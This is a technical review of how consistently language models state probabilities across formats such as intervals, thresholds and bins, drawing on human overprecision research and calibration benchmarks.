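# Consistency of Language Models' Probability Judgments Across Elicitation Methods

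## Ways to ask for a probability, and what agreement between them means

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about something uncertain with a probability, and there are several ways to ask. A user who wants to know a building's height can request a best guess, a range that probably contains the answer, the chance that the building is taller than a given height, or a table of probabilities covering every possible height. An elicitation procedure consists of the wording, the response format, the order of the questions and the method of extracting the answer from the model. Cross-format consistency is agreement between answers about the same quantity in different response formats, after conversion to a common form.

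Agreement between formats matters to anyone who relies on a model's probabilities, because most users pick one format and never see what another would have produced. It also bears on whether those probabilities are credences, meaning degrees of belief in a statement, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. If a model's answers all come from one set of credences, they should differ between formats only by rounding. People often fail this standard too, and whether a language model has credences at all is a separate question.

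### One height, one curve

The cumulative distribution F fully describes a person's or model's uncertainty about a building's unknown height, where F(x) is the probability that the height is at or below x. F rises from near 0 at implausibly low heights to 1. For example, the belief might be normal (bell-shaped), with a median of 300 m and a standard deviation of 50 m. Each common question format elicits part of this curve.

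| Format | Question | In terms of F | Answer under this belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | How tall is the building? | one summary of F, for instance the median | 300 m |
| Quantile | Which height has a 95% chance of not being exceeded? | the x where F(x) = 0.95 | 382 m |
| Interval production | Give a 90% interval. | the x where F(x) = 0.05, and the x where F(x) = 0.95 | 218 to 382 m |
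| Interval evaluation | What is the chance that the height lies between 250 and 350 m? | F(350) − F(250) | 68% |
| Probability at a threshold | What is the chance of more than 350 m? | 1 − F(350) | 16% |
| Bracketing | Is the height more likely above or below 400 m? And 200 m? | a search for the x where F(x) = 0.5 | closes in on 300 m |
| Distribution over bins | What are the chances of under 200 m, 200–250, 250–300, 300–350, 350–400 and over 400 m? | differences of F between bin edges | 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2% |

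In a normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the median, so the lower bound is 300 − 1.645 × 50, or about 218 m. The upper bound follows by symmetry. A height of 350 m is one standard deviation above the median, and 16% of the probability lies above it.

Quantile questions and threshold questions are the same question with a different unknown. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) defines the quantile q for probability α by F(q) = α. A quantile question gives the model α and asks for q, which here is a height, while a threshold question gives it q and asks for α. Bracketing finds a quantile without requiring the model to produce either number. The questioner halves the range after each answer of "above" or "below", so ten questions narrow a range of 800 m to less than one metre. This search finds the median. To find the 95%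 quantile, the questioner has to ask at each threshold whether the chance of exceeding it is more or less than 5%.

Analysts have used most of these formats for decades to interview human experts. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, covers four ways to elicit a probability distribution from an expert. In the bisection method, the expert splits the range into two equally likely parts, then splits each part the same way. The tertile method uses three equally likely parts instead. In the probability method, the expert gives the chances of ranges that the analyst has chosen. In the trial roulette method, as the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes it, the expert stacks chips on the bins of a histogram, and each bin's share of the chips is its probability.

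Every format except the full curve leaves gaps that must be filled before two formats can be compared. *Prior knowledge elicitation* gives two options for a histogram, using it as it stands or fitting a parametric curve such as a normal to it. The choice affects the result. For the six bins in the table, drawing straight lines between the cumulative probabilities at the bin edges gives a 90% interval of 210 to 390 m instead of 218 to 382 m. Both intervals come from the same belief, so the 8 m difference at each end is due to the straight lines and is not evidence of inconsistency.

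### Contradictions with and without an assumed shape

Suppose a model gives 270 to 330 m as its 90% interval, and in another call gives 16% for "above 350 m". If the distribution is normal, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 m (30 divided by 1.645). A value of 350 m is then 2.7 standard deviations above the middle, and the probability of exceeding it is about 0.3%. The stated 16% is about fifty times what the interval implies.

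The figure of 0.3% assumes a normal distribution. A distribution with a narrow peak and a long upper tail could have the same interval and a much larger chance of exceeding 350 m. If the interval is equal-tailed, with 5% on each side, at most 5% of the probability lies above 330 m, and so at most 5% lies above 350 m. If it is not equal-tailed, the whole 10% outside the interval could lie above 330 m, so the limit is 10%. An answer of 16% is therefore impossible under any shape and any reading of the interval. An answer of 7% is possible only if the interval is not equal-tailed, while 4% is possible under either reading, though not with the normal curve that the tester assumed.

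An old argument from the philosophy of probability illustrates the difference by treating a probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The interval implies a price of 10 cents for a ticket on "outside 270 to 330 m", and the threshold answer implies a price of 16 cents for a ticket on "above 350 m". A trader who buys the first ticket from the model and sells it the second starts 6 cents ahead. If the building is taller than 350 m, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it is below 270 m, or between 330 and 350 m, only the trader's ticket pays. The trader therefore gains at least 6 cents whatever the height. If the threshold answer were 4% instead of 16%, no such trade would exist, and a tester who still called the pair inconsistent would have to justify assuming a normal distribution.

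Several other contradictions can also be detected without assuming a shape for the distribution. Quantiles can cross, as when the 80% quantile is lower than the 60% quantile. A model can also give a narrower event a higher probability, such as 16% for "above 350 m" and 20% for "above 400 m", even though every building taller than 400 m is also taller than 350 m. Both errors would require the cumulative distribution F to decrease as height increases, which is impossible. Probabilities for non-overlapping bins that cover every height must sum to 100%, so a total of 110% is also a contradiction.

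The word "interval" is also ambiguous. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) distinguishes among the equal-tailed interval, the shortest interval with the required probability, and the modal interval, which has a fixed length and captures as much probability as possible. The equal-tailed and shortest 90% intervals are the same for a bell curve but can differ substantially for a lopsided distribution.

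### What a best guess leaves open

Many quantities, such as incomes, death tolls and the number of employees at a company, have lopsided distributions. A standard model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal. If a lognormal distribution has a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, its mean is about 165, because a few very large values pull the average up. Its mode, where the density peaks, is about 37. Any of the three could be called the "best guess", but they fall at different points on F, with about 16% of the probability below the mode, 50% below the median and 69% below the mean. The 90% intervals also differ. The equal-tailed interval runs from 19 to 518, while the shortest runs from about 4 to 361.

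In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) concludes that a request for "some" point forecast is close to meaningless unless the questioner names the summary wanted or the score in advance. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared rival forecasters, including a statistician who knew the process exactly and always forecast the true mean, and a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in that skewed process the median was less than half the mean. The mean minimizes expected squared error, and on that score the statistician did much better, 5.07 against 7.61.

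The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks human forecasters for both point predictions and probability distributions for economic growth and inflation. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) found that most point predictions were close to the centre of the same forecaster's distribution, though they tended to be somewhat more optimistic about the economy than the distributions.

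A language model's answers can seem inconsistent when they are not. If a model gives 165 as its single number for a skewed quantity and a distribution with a median of 100, the two may agree perfectly, because the single number could be the mean. Specifying the summary in the question, such as the mean or the median, avoids this confusion. *Eliciting a Median*, one of the economist Paul Healy's question templates for experimenters, asks for the quiz score that a random person is equally likely to fall below or exceed. That wording leaves much less to interpretation than "your best guess".

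### Scores that reward the true belief

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a penalty. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) defines a rule as strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by stating their true belief.

The Brier score is the simplest example. Its penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone whose real credence in "above 350 m" is 16% expects a penalty of 0.16(1 − p)² + 0.84p², which is 0.134 at p = 0.16, 0.147 at p = 0.05 and 0.154 at p = 0.30. The expected penalty exceeds its minimum by the squared difference between the stated and the real credence, so stating a probability that is too high or too low increases it. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule in the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation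 and forecast evaluation* (2025), gives a penalty of −log p when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it does not, so the penalty for a confident mistake is extremely large.

The counterpart for whole distributions is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier penalty for "at or below x" over every threshold x and so grades all of F at once. Quantiles can also be scored. For the 95% quantile, each metre by which the true height exceeds the stated value adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each metre by which it falls short adds 0.05. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated height is one that the building has a 5% chance of exceeding. No such rule exists for the mode of a continuous quantity. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) extends this known result by showing that the mode cannot be obtained indirectly either, through other summaries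 that a score can reward. Answers to a request for "the most likely value" therefore cannot be graded in the usual way.

Experimenters pay human subjects according to such rules to give them a reason to answer truthfully. With language models, researchers mostly use the rules to score answers against the facts. Good scores don't show that two formats agree, because the formats can earn the same average score over a thousand questions while giving different probabilities on every one.

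### Calibration, coherence, consistency, repeatability

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% should be true. For intervals, the corresponding check compares the nominal level, say 90%, with the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A tester needs the true answers for both checks. A set of probabilities is coherent when it follows the rules of probability, which a tester can check without knowing the true answers.

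*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows how much calibration and coherence can differ. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence carries no information about any particular question, and if it assigns 70% to two rival answers, only one of which can be right, the probabilities sum to 140%. A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated. If it treated every 300 m tower as 500 m tall, give or take 10 m, its intervals, thresholds and bins would all fit one probability curve, but its 90% intervals would never contain the true height.

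Cross-format consistency is coherence between probability judgments given in different formats. Checking it requires converting answers from one format to another, which can introduce errors. A model can be coherent within each format but inconsistent between them. For example, if all its threshold answers fit a standard deviation of 50 m and all its intervals fit one of 18 m, each set is coherent on its own, but the two sets contradict each other.

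A model is repeatable if it gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The model with the narrow interval and the 16% could return that pair on every call, which would make it perfectly repeatable but still contradictory. High repeatability can even be a sign of a problem. Matta and colleagues tested a version of the open model Qwen whose stated confidence was near 100% on almost everything. Rephrasing a question barely changed that confidence. Two-step questions also looked consistent with their parts, because the product of two numbers near 1.0 is also near 1.0. Matta and colleagues reasonably treat this as an artefact of saturation.

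### Three readouts

Nearly everything so far also applies to human experts. Language models are more complicated because we can read the probability from more than one place.

The obvious way to get a probability from a model is to have it write one in its answer, which is called a verbalised probability. This works with every model and every format, but the numbers are coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labelled a standard set of short texts and stated its confidence each time. It used eight different values in the whole dataset, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. With so few values, rounding alone can make two formats differ by several points.

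Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, a short chunk of text such as a word or part of a number. Some providers let users see these probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, one can divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For a quantity, *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) restricts the answer to a whole number that stands for an order of magnitude, collects the probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token, and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives a distribution from a single call. However, a token probability applies to specific text, and "300", "300 m" and "around 300" are different texts even when they express the same estimate. It also depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed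 only the prompt before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

The remaining readout is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the same question many times with randomness switched on and counts the answers. If 16 of 100 sampled heights exceed 350 m, the readout is 16%, and the sorted samples also give quantiles. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses samples this way to define a model's distribution over numbers. Matta and colleagues point out that treating the result as a credence assumes that the randomness of text generation matches the model's uncertainty about the world, and they say this assumption usually goes unstated. One reason to doubt it is that the amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of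 zero, nearly every sample gives the same height, although the building's height is no more certain than before.

Format and readout can be chosen independently. For "above 350 m", one can take the written percentage, the token probability of "yes", or the share of "yes" in fifty samples. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three readouts, along with verbal hedges such as "probably", on the same 1,000 questions in each language. Merdjanovska and colleagues combine two readouts by reading the token probabilities of the digits in the written percentage and averaging over them, which raised the number of distinct values from eight to at least 630. The choice of readout often depends on the resources available. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) has the model write out a full distribution in one query because the other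 two readouts were not feasible at the scale of the study. A test of formats should hold the readout fixed, because a gap between a written interval and a token-based threshold probability could come from the change in format or the change in readout.

### How large a gap counts

A single comparison can establish little about whether two elicitation methods agree. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) describes a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and asks how likely it is that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, the model answered 2%. Asked in a separate call for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, close to the single answer, but the plain average of the same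 five estimates is 2.3%, so the choice of average affects the result more here than the choice of format. A second call with either prompt might also have produced 1% or 3%. Jhang offers the pair as an illustration of the method and draws no conclusion from it.

Sampling noise, the variation between identical calls, and rewording noise, the variation between different wordings of the same question, can both be mistaken for inconsistency. Suppose a model's direct answer for "above 350 m" is 12%, while the probabilities it assigns to bins imply 18%. If identical calls have a standard deviation of 5 points in each format, the difference between two single calls has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable. Averaging ten calls per format reduces that standard deviation to about 2.2 points, which makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for the same gap. The wording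 could still explain it, because repeating one phrasing ten times doesn't average out the effects of that phrasing.

Each kind of noise therefore needs its own measurement. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) runs 200 test prompts again with a new random seed and uses the average difference between paired answers as the noise floor. To measure rewording noise, Potash (2026) words a subset of the questions in *Latent Coherence* three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Potash also sends every related question in a separate call. If the model could see its earlier answers, it could use arithmetic to make the new ones fit, and the test would measure that arithmetic.

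Potash compared the probabilities models gave directly with those implied by their answers about parts of the same problem. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the two. Removing the noise caused by rewording the question eliminated most of GLM's gap, but Gemini's answers still contradicted each other however Potash phrased the question.

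## Experiments on people: how the question changes the stated uncertainty

Psychologists found contradictions like Gemini's in people half a century ago. How much uncertainty people express about a quantity depends on how the experimenter asks, an effect psychologists call format dependence. It usually appears as overprecision, which means stating intervals or distributions that are too narrow for what one knows. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave 90% intervals that contained the true value only about 30 to 35% of the time. Some other ways of asking for the same information remove most of the overprecision.

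### Two groups, opposite errors

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration in 1974. One group of participants gave 10% and 90% quantiles for quantities such as the Dow Jones average on a future date. The true value should have fallen below the lower quantile 10% of the time and above the upper quantile 10% of the time. These rates averaged 24%, so the intervals between the quantiles contained the true value 52% of the time instead of 80%.

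Another group saw the median of these answers for each quantity and gave the odds that the median exceeded the true value. They erred in the opposite direction. Events they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, calculate that an interval these people would have given a 32% chance of containing the true value contained it 48% of the time.

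The two groups' answers conflict regardless of the true values. The people giving quantiles chose numbers that they thought left a 10% chance of a more extreme outcome, but the people giving odds on the same numbers put that chance at 34%.

Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a starting number. People giving quantiles start from a best guess and adjust too little, so their intervals are too narrow. Insufficient adjustment also affects people giving odds, who start from 50–50 and end with probabilities too close to 50%. Block and Harper quote an imagined example of the narrow interval, in which a person estimates how many foreign cars the United States imported in 1968. The person works from the population to the number of cars, then to new cars, then to the foreign share, and arrives at 900,000. To get a 98% range, the person adds and subtracts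 a few hundred thousand, without allowing for the fact that any step in the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

Block and Harper tested the explanation directly. If people already start from a silent best guess, making them write it down should leave their ranges unchanged, or narrow them by making the anchor more prominent. Five experiments, with between 46 and 150 people in each, included quantities that most people don't know, such as the area of Singapore. These are the results for the unfamiliar quantities:

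| Before giving a range, participants | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| made no guess | 35% | 34–35% |
| thought of a best guess without writing it down | not tested | 35% |
| wrote down a best guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
| read another person's best guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |

Writing down a guess raised coverage, which a strict version of the anchoring explanation rules out. Reading another person's guess made no significant difference to coverage. It did shift participants' ranges, whose centres correlated with the supplied number at about 0.4 to 0.5, so an anchor can move a range without narrowing it.

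Block and Harper suspect that writing down a guess makes people notice how little they know. Participants rated, on a ten-point scale, their ability to estimate each quantity. The average rating was 3.5 among those who had written a guess, 4.3 among those with no guess, and 5.1 among those who had read someone else's guess.

In the table, the 90% ranges contained the true value no more often than the 50% ranges, and they were hardly any wider. Among people who went straight to the range, the upper bound averaged 3.3 to 4.0 times the lower bound at 50%, and 3.5 to 3.9 times at 90%. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the requested probability seems to have had almost no effect on the answers.

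### Producing an interval and judging one

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) compared asking people for an interval with asking them about a single threshold, such as the probability that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants. People were extremely overconfident when they gave intervals, but their threshold probabilities were fairly realistic. In experiments of this kind, intervals that people are 100% sure of often contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

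That comparison was imperfect because a threshold question concerns one tail of the distribution and an interval involves both. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) removed this difference. Twenty students each produced intervals for the populations of 120 countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Twenty other students saw the same intervals and estimated the probability that each contained the true population. The students who produced the intervals were significantly more overconfident than those who evaluated them. The evaluators' average probability exceeded the proportion of intervals that contained the true population by only about 10 percentage points.

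When the evaluators went on to produce their own intervals for the same countries, they were as overconfident as the original producers, so they were not better judges. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found in two further experiments that overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated intervals instead of producing them.

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a procedure that uses evaluation to construct intervals. The experimenter picks a target probability, such as 90%, then shows participants an interval and asks how likely it is to contain the true value. If the answer is above 90%, the next interval is narrower, and if it is below, the next is wider. The procedure stops when the stated probability matches the target. It works like bracketing, except that it searches for a width instead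 of a threshold. The resulting intervals were less overprecise than those participants produced directly, but when participants went back to producing intervals directly, their intervals were too narrow again.

Soll and Klayman (2004) made a much smaller change, to how participants gave an 80% interval. Some gave a single range, while others answered two questions, giving a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. Both versions ask for the 10% and 90% quantiles, but separate questions modestly reduced overprecision. Soll and Klayman suggest that people search their memory again for each question and find different evidence. But in an experiment by Haran and colleagues, described below, separate bounds and a single range had exactly the same coverage.

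Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked software developers how long various tasks would take and varied the confidence level they requested. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that the developers gave equally wide intervals whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. The developers were estimating their own kind of work, yet they showed the same pattern as in Block and Harper's table. Hansson and colleagues' students did widen their intervals as the probability rose, but each student answered at all three levels and could see the number change, whereas someone who sees only "90%" may read it as "pretty sure".

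### Probabilities for every bin

Haran and colleagues thought that people leave unlikely values out of their intervals because those values never come to mind. To address this, they divided the whole range of possible values into bins and asked for a probability for each one.

In Haran and colleagues' first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents predicted the city's high temperature one month ahead in three formats. To get a 90% interval from the bins, the researchers started with the most probable bin and added neighbouring bins until the total probability reached 90%, taking a fraction of the last bin where necessary.

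| Format | Coverage at a nominal 90% | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One 90% interval | 74% | 24°F |
| Separate 5% and 95% quantiles | 74% | 33°F |
| Nine temperature bins | 88% | 32°F |

The bins appear to have eliminated overprecision, but everyone was predicting the weather in one city at roughly the same time, and the actual highs all fell between 67 and 73°F. The 88% is the share of people whose intervals contained a high in that narrow range, so it is weak evidence of how often one person's intervals would be right across many questions. A second experiment, in which 116 people predicted the temperature in Washington, shows that coverage depends heavily on the target. Coverage was 29% for ordinary 90% intervals and 74% for bins. The advantage of bins was even larger than in the first experiment, but their coverage was still well below 90%.

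Dividing the range into finer bins also led people to state narrower intervals. *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran's doctoral dissertation, reports that people with ten bins between the extremes gave a non-zero probability to 4.2 bins on average, and people with twenty did so for 6.4. If the belief stays the same, halving the width of the bins should roughly double the number used, but the number rose by only about half.

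Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, raise a more basic objection. People shown a row of empty bins may feel they should put something in most of them, including ones they consider impossible. That would widen the implied interval without making anyone less confident. To test this, Hu and Simmons had participants make a prediction, randomly assigned them to fill in bins or not, and then asked everyone the same questions about their confidence in the prediction.

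Hu and Simmons expected people to become less confident after distributing probabilities across bins of possible outcomes. In ten preregistered studies, filling in bins sometimes had no effect but usually raised confidence. In a study of 583 American football fans, those who filled in bins put the chance that their predicted score was within five points about 4 percentage points higher than those who did nothing extra. In another study, 1,816 people predicted survey answers. Those who filled in bins put their chance of being close about 3 percentage points higher than those who gave a 90% interval, whether they filled in the bins before or after predicting. Hu and Simmons conclude that distributing probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

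In most of the studies where they checked, Hu and Simmons also replicated the wider intervals that Haran and colleagues had found. The same exercise thus made people look less certain when judged by their intervals and, if anything, more certain when judged by their answers to the confidence questions. The confidence questions seem to measure belief better here, because among the football fans, stated probabilities correlated much more strongly with willingness to bet on the prediction than interval widths did. The correlation with betting was −0.05 for the width of a person's 90% interval and −0.11 for the width implied by the bins.

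Haran and colleagues found some evidence that using bins changes how people think, not just their answers, because people who had used bins gave wider ordinary intervals afterwards. But in Haran's later experiments this carryover appeared only under some conditions, and Hu and Simmons could not reproduce it in their own study.

*Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) compared bins with a method that has no preset values. In the experiment, 282 people judged five quantities, including the number of dots on a screen and the sum of ten dice. Some gave probabilities for four bins. Others gave three point predictions, with penalties that made the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles the best answers. For the 75% quantile, the penalty for guessing too low was three times the penalty for guessing too high. Point predictions were faster to give, but neither method was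 always more accurate. Bins were more accurate for the dots, while point predictions improved more when participants received a strong hint. After such a hint, the point predictions also agreed better with a later investment choice.

Eyting and Schmidt suspected that the bin edges were acting as anchors, so they showed 45 new participants a screen with 225 dots. Moving the edges up by 50 dots raised the average of the reported distributions by about 40. Halving the width of the bins cut the standard deviation by about 11 dots, or 70%. Some of this could be an artefact of placing each bin's probability at its midpoint. Anyone who thought there were 120 dots would appear to give a higher estimate once the lowest bin covered everything under 200. The effects are large enough that a test of consistency using bins should try more than one set of edges.

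The question format can change what a study concludes about people. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that older people expressed more certainty that they knew the truth. This pattern was strongest when the researchers asked for probabilities and absent when they asked for quantiles or intervals.

### A few remembered cases

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) presents the naive sampling model to explain why producing an interval and evaluating one give different results. In this model, people accurately describe the evidence in their heads but treat a small sample as if it were the whole population.

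Suppose someone who doesn't know Burma's population has to estimate it. The person knows that Burma is in Asia, so other Asian countries become the reference class. A few of their populations come to mind, say 10, 30, 50 and 100 million. What happens next depends on the question:

- **Interval evaluation.** Asked for the probability that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, the person counts. Two of the four countries are in that range, so the answer is 50%.
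- **Interval production.** Asked for an interval that is certain to contain Burma's population, the person gives the range of the sample, 10 to 100 million. For a 50% interval, the person gives the middle half of the sample.

The counting method has no systematic error. If 60% of Asian countries are in a range, on average 60% of a random sample will be too. Individual answers can still be far off, since someone who recalls four countries can only answer 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

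The range of a sample, by contrast, is systematically too narrow. If someone remembers n values, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. It falls outside the remembered range only if it is the lowest or the highest, which has probability 2/(n + 1). The range therefore contains it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 50% for three remembered values, 60% for four and 75% for seven. Someone would need to remember 19 values for the range to contain the true one 90% of the time.

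Intervals below 100% have the same problem. Hansson and colleagues calculate that with four cases from a normal distribution, a nominal 50% interval has 39% coverage even if centred correctly, because small samples understate the spread. The centre is usually wrong too, which reduces coverage to 34%. They also simulated the whole process with the populations of 188 countries and samples of three to seven. The simulated judges were badly overconfident when producing intervals and close to realistic when evaluating them, much like the students.

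The explanation depends on the evaluator recalling different cases than the producer did. Someone who evaluates the range 10 to 100 million with the same four countries in mind will find all four inside and answer 100%. Hansson and colleagues point out that identical samples would produce no format dependence, and suggest that partly shared samples explain the students' remaining 10 points of overconfidence.

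Hu and Simmons's football fans fit this part of the account. They were evaluating an interval, but it was centred on their own prediction, with five points either side, so they probably judged it with the same evidence that had produced the prediction. On average they put the chance of being within five points at 60.5%, and they were right 37.7% of the time. The size of the error is harder to explain. If scores are normally distributed, someone who predicts the average of four remembered games and then counts how many were within five points of it would answer about 47%, and would reach 60% only if they remembered just two games.

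Only 40% of the intervals that people are 100% sure of contain the true value, which also implies a sample of between two and three. Either people rely on remarkably little evidence, or something else adds to their overconfidence.

Independent evidence also supports the idea that people rely on small samples. In four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), participants sometimes guessed values that, when asked, they showed they knew were the least likely to occur. Averaging a handful of cases can produce such guesses, because when values cluster at two extremes, the average of a few can fall in the middle, where values are rare. A model in which people draw a sample limited by short-term memory after hearing the question predicted the data better than one in which they had already summarised a large sample. Later sampling models of judgment, such as the one in *The samplr package*,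 use the same explanation for intervals.

### Accuracy against informativeness

A rival explanation is that people know their intervals are risky but give them anyway because a wide interval is useless. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) illustrates this with two estimates of a house's selling price: $480,000 to $520,000, and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide estimate is correct, but many people would probably still prefer the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster showed in the 1990s that people care about both accuracy and informativeness when giving intervals and when judging other people's.

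On this view, people asked for a "90% interval" try to give a helpful answer, as they would in conversation. When they are instead asked for the probability of a given interval, they have no width to choose, so they have less reason to adjust their answer to be helpful. The gap between producing and evaluating intervals therefore fits both explanations.

The effect of expertise also fits both explanations. McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one half. Experts gave narrower intervals with midpoints closer to the truth, but the two effects cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident. This is the expected result if people trade accuracy for informativeness.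 Naive sampling also predicts it if memory limits everyone to about four cases. The chance that the range of recalled cases contains the true value depends only on the number of cases, so an expert whose four cases are more relevant gives a narrower, better-centred interval that is wrong just as often. The result counts only against a version of naive sampling in which experts recall more cases than novices.

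Varying the requested probability separates the explanations better. If people read quantiles off a sample, their intervals should be much wider at 90% than at 50%. The intervals given by Teigen and Jørgensen's developers and by Block and Harper's participants were not. Naive sampling does not obviously explain this result, but it is what we would expect if people simply give a range narrow enough to be useful. The widening in Hansson and colleagues' experiment favours sampling, but participants who see all three probability levels may widen their intervals just because the instructions suggest they should.

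Paying people for accuracy should also distinguish the informativeness account from naive sampling. It gives people a reason to stop sacrificing accuracy for informativeness, but doesn't help someone who mistakes a sample of four cases for the whole population. Asking for frequencies, such as how many of a set of intervals contain the true value, and adding monetary incentives together cut measured overconfidence by about 65%. The experimenters attributed the narrow intervals to a deep aversion to broad ones. But naive sampling also predicts an improvement from frequency questions, because they ask for a proportion, so only the part of the reduction due to money would favour the informativeness account.

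The study of football fans is evidence against the idea that people give narrow intervals to be informative. Hu and Simmons fixed the width at five points either side, so the fans could not narrow the interval, and they were still overconfident by 23 percentage points. A preference for informative answers also doesn't explain why Lindskog and colleagues' participants guessed values they knew to be unlikely.

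Neither explanation is enough on its own. Small samples explain why some overconfidence remains when the experimenter sets the interval's width, and a preference for narrow answers explains why the widths people choose don't depend on the requested probability.

### What to expect from a language model

The human experiments suggest a simple test for a language model that doesn't require knowing the true values. A researcher asks the model for a 90% interval in one call, and in a separate call asks for the probability that the quantity lies between those two bounds, without saying where they came from. If the model behaves like people, the second answer will be well below 90%.

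A tester who knows the true values can also check whether the model's intervals look as if they came from a small sample. Intervals read off four cases have coverage of about 60% at a nominal 100% and about 34% at a nominal 50%, so a single sample size must fit the results at every level. If the intervals are instead equally wide at every level, the requested probability has no effect on them, as with the software developers. If the tester shifts the bin edges, as Eyting and Schmidt did, the implied average should move with them.

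A model could pass the production and evaluation test and still be overprecise. If it draws on the same narrow evidence in both calls, it will give a narrow interval and then assign that interval a high probability.

The tests used on people apply to models better than the explanations of the results do. Short-term memory limits how many countries a student can keep in mind, but a model can list fifty populations before answering. A model might also give narrow intervals because it learned from text by people who do, without sampling anything, so finding the same pattern in a model would not show that it has the same cause. The desire to seem helpful could have a counterpart in training if the people who rate a model's answers prefer precise ones. Payment has no counterpart in an ordinary prompt, because a promise of money changes the wording but pays the model nothing. A tester should therefore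 treat any effect of the promise as noise from rewording.

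## Benchmarks that check models' intervals against the truth

Language models' intervals miss the true value far more often than their stated probabilities imply. Researchers measure this by asking for intervals on questions with known answers and counting how many contain the true value. This mainly tests calibration, but some researchers ask the same questions at several confidence levels. That also tests consistency, because a single probability distribution determines how much wider the 99% interval must be than the 90% one.

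### How often the intervals contain the truth

*LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a set of 1,000 order-of-magnitude puzzles from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One puzzle is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The model answers with an interval between two whole-number powers of ten, such as 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴. Three small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave intervals at nominal confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and coverage barely changed as the nominal level rose.

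Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions to eleven larger and newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They computed the answers from raw data on health, personality and jobs so that the models could not recall a published figure. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 9.5%.

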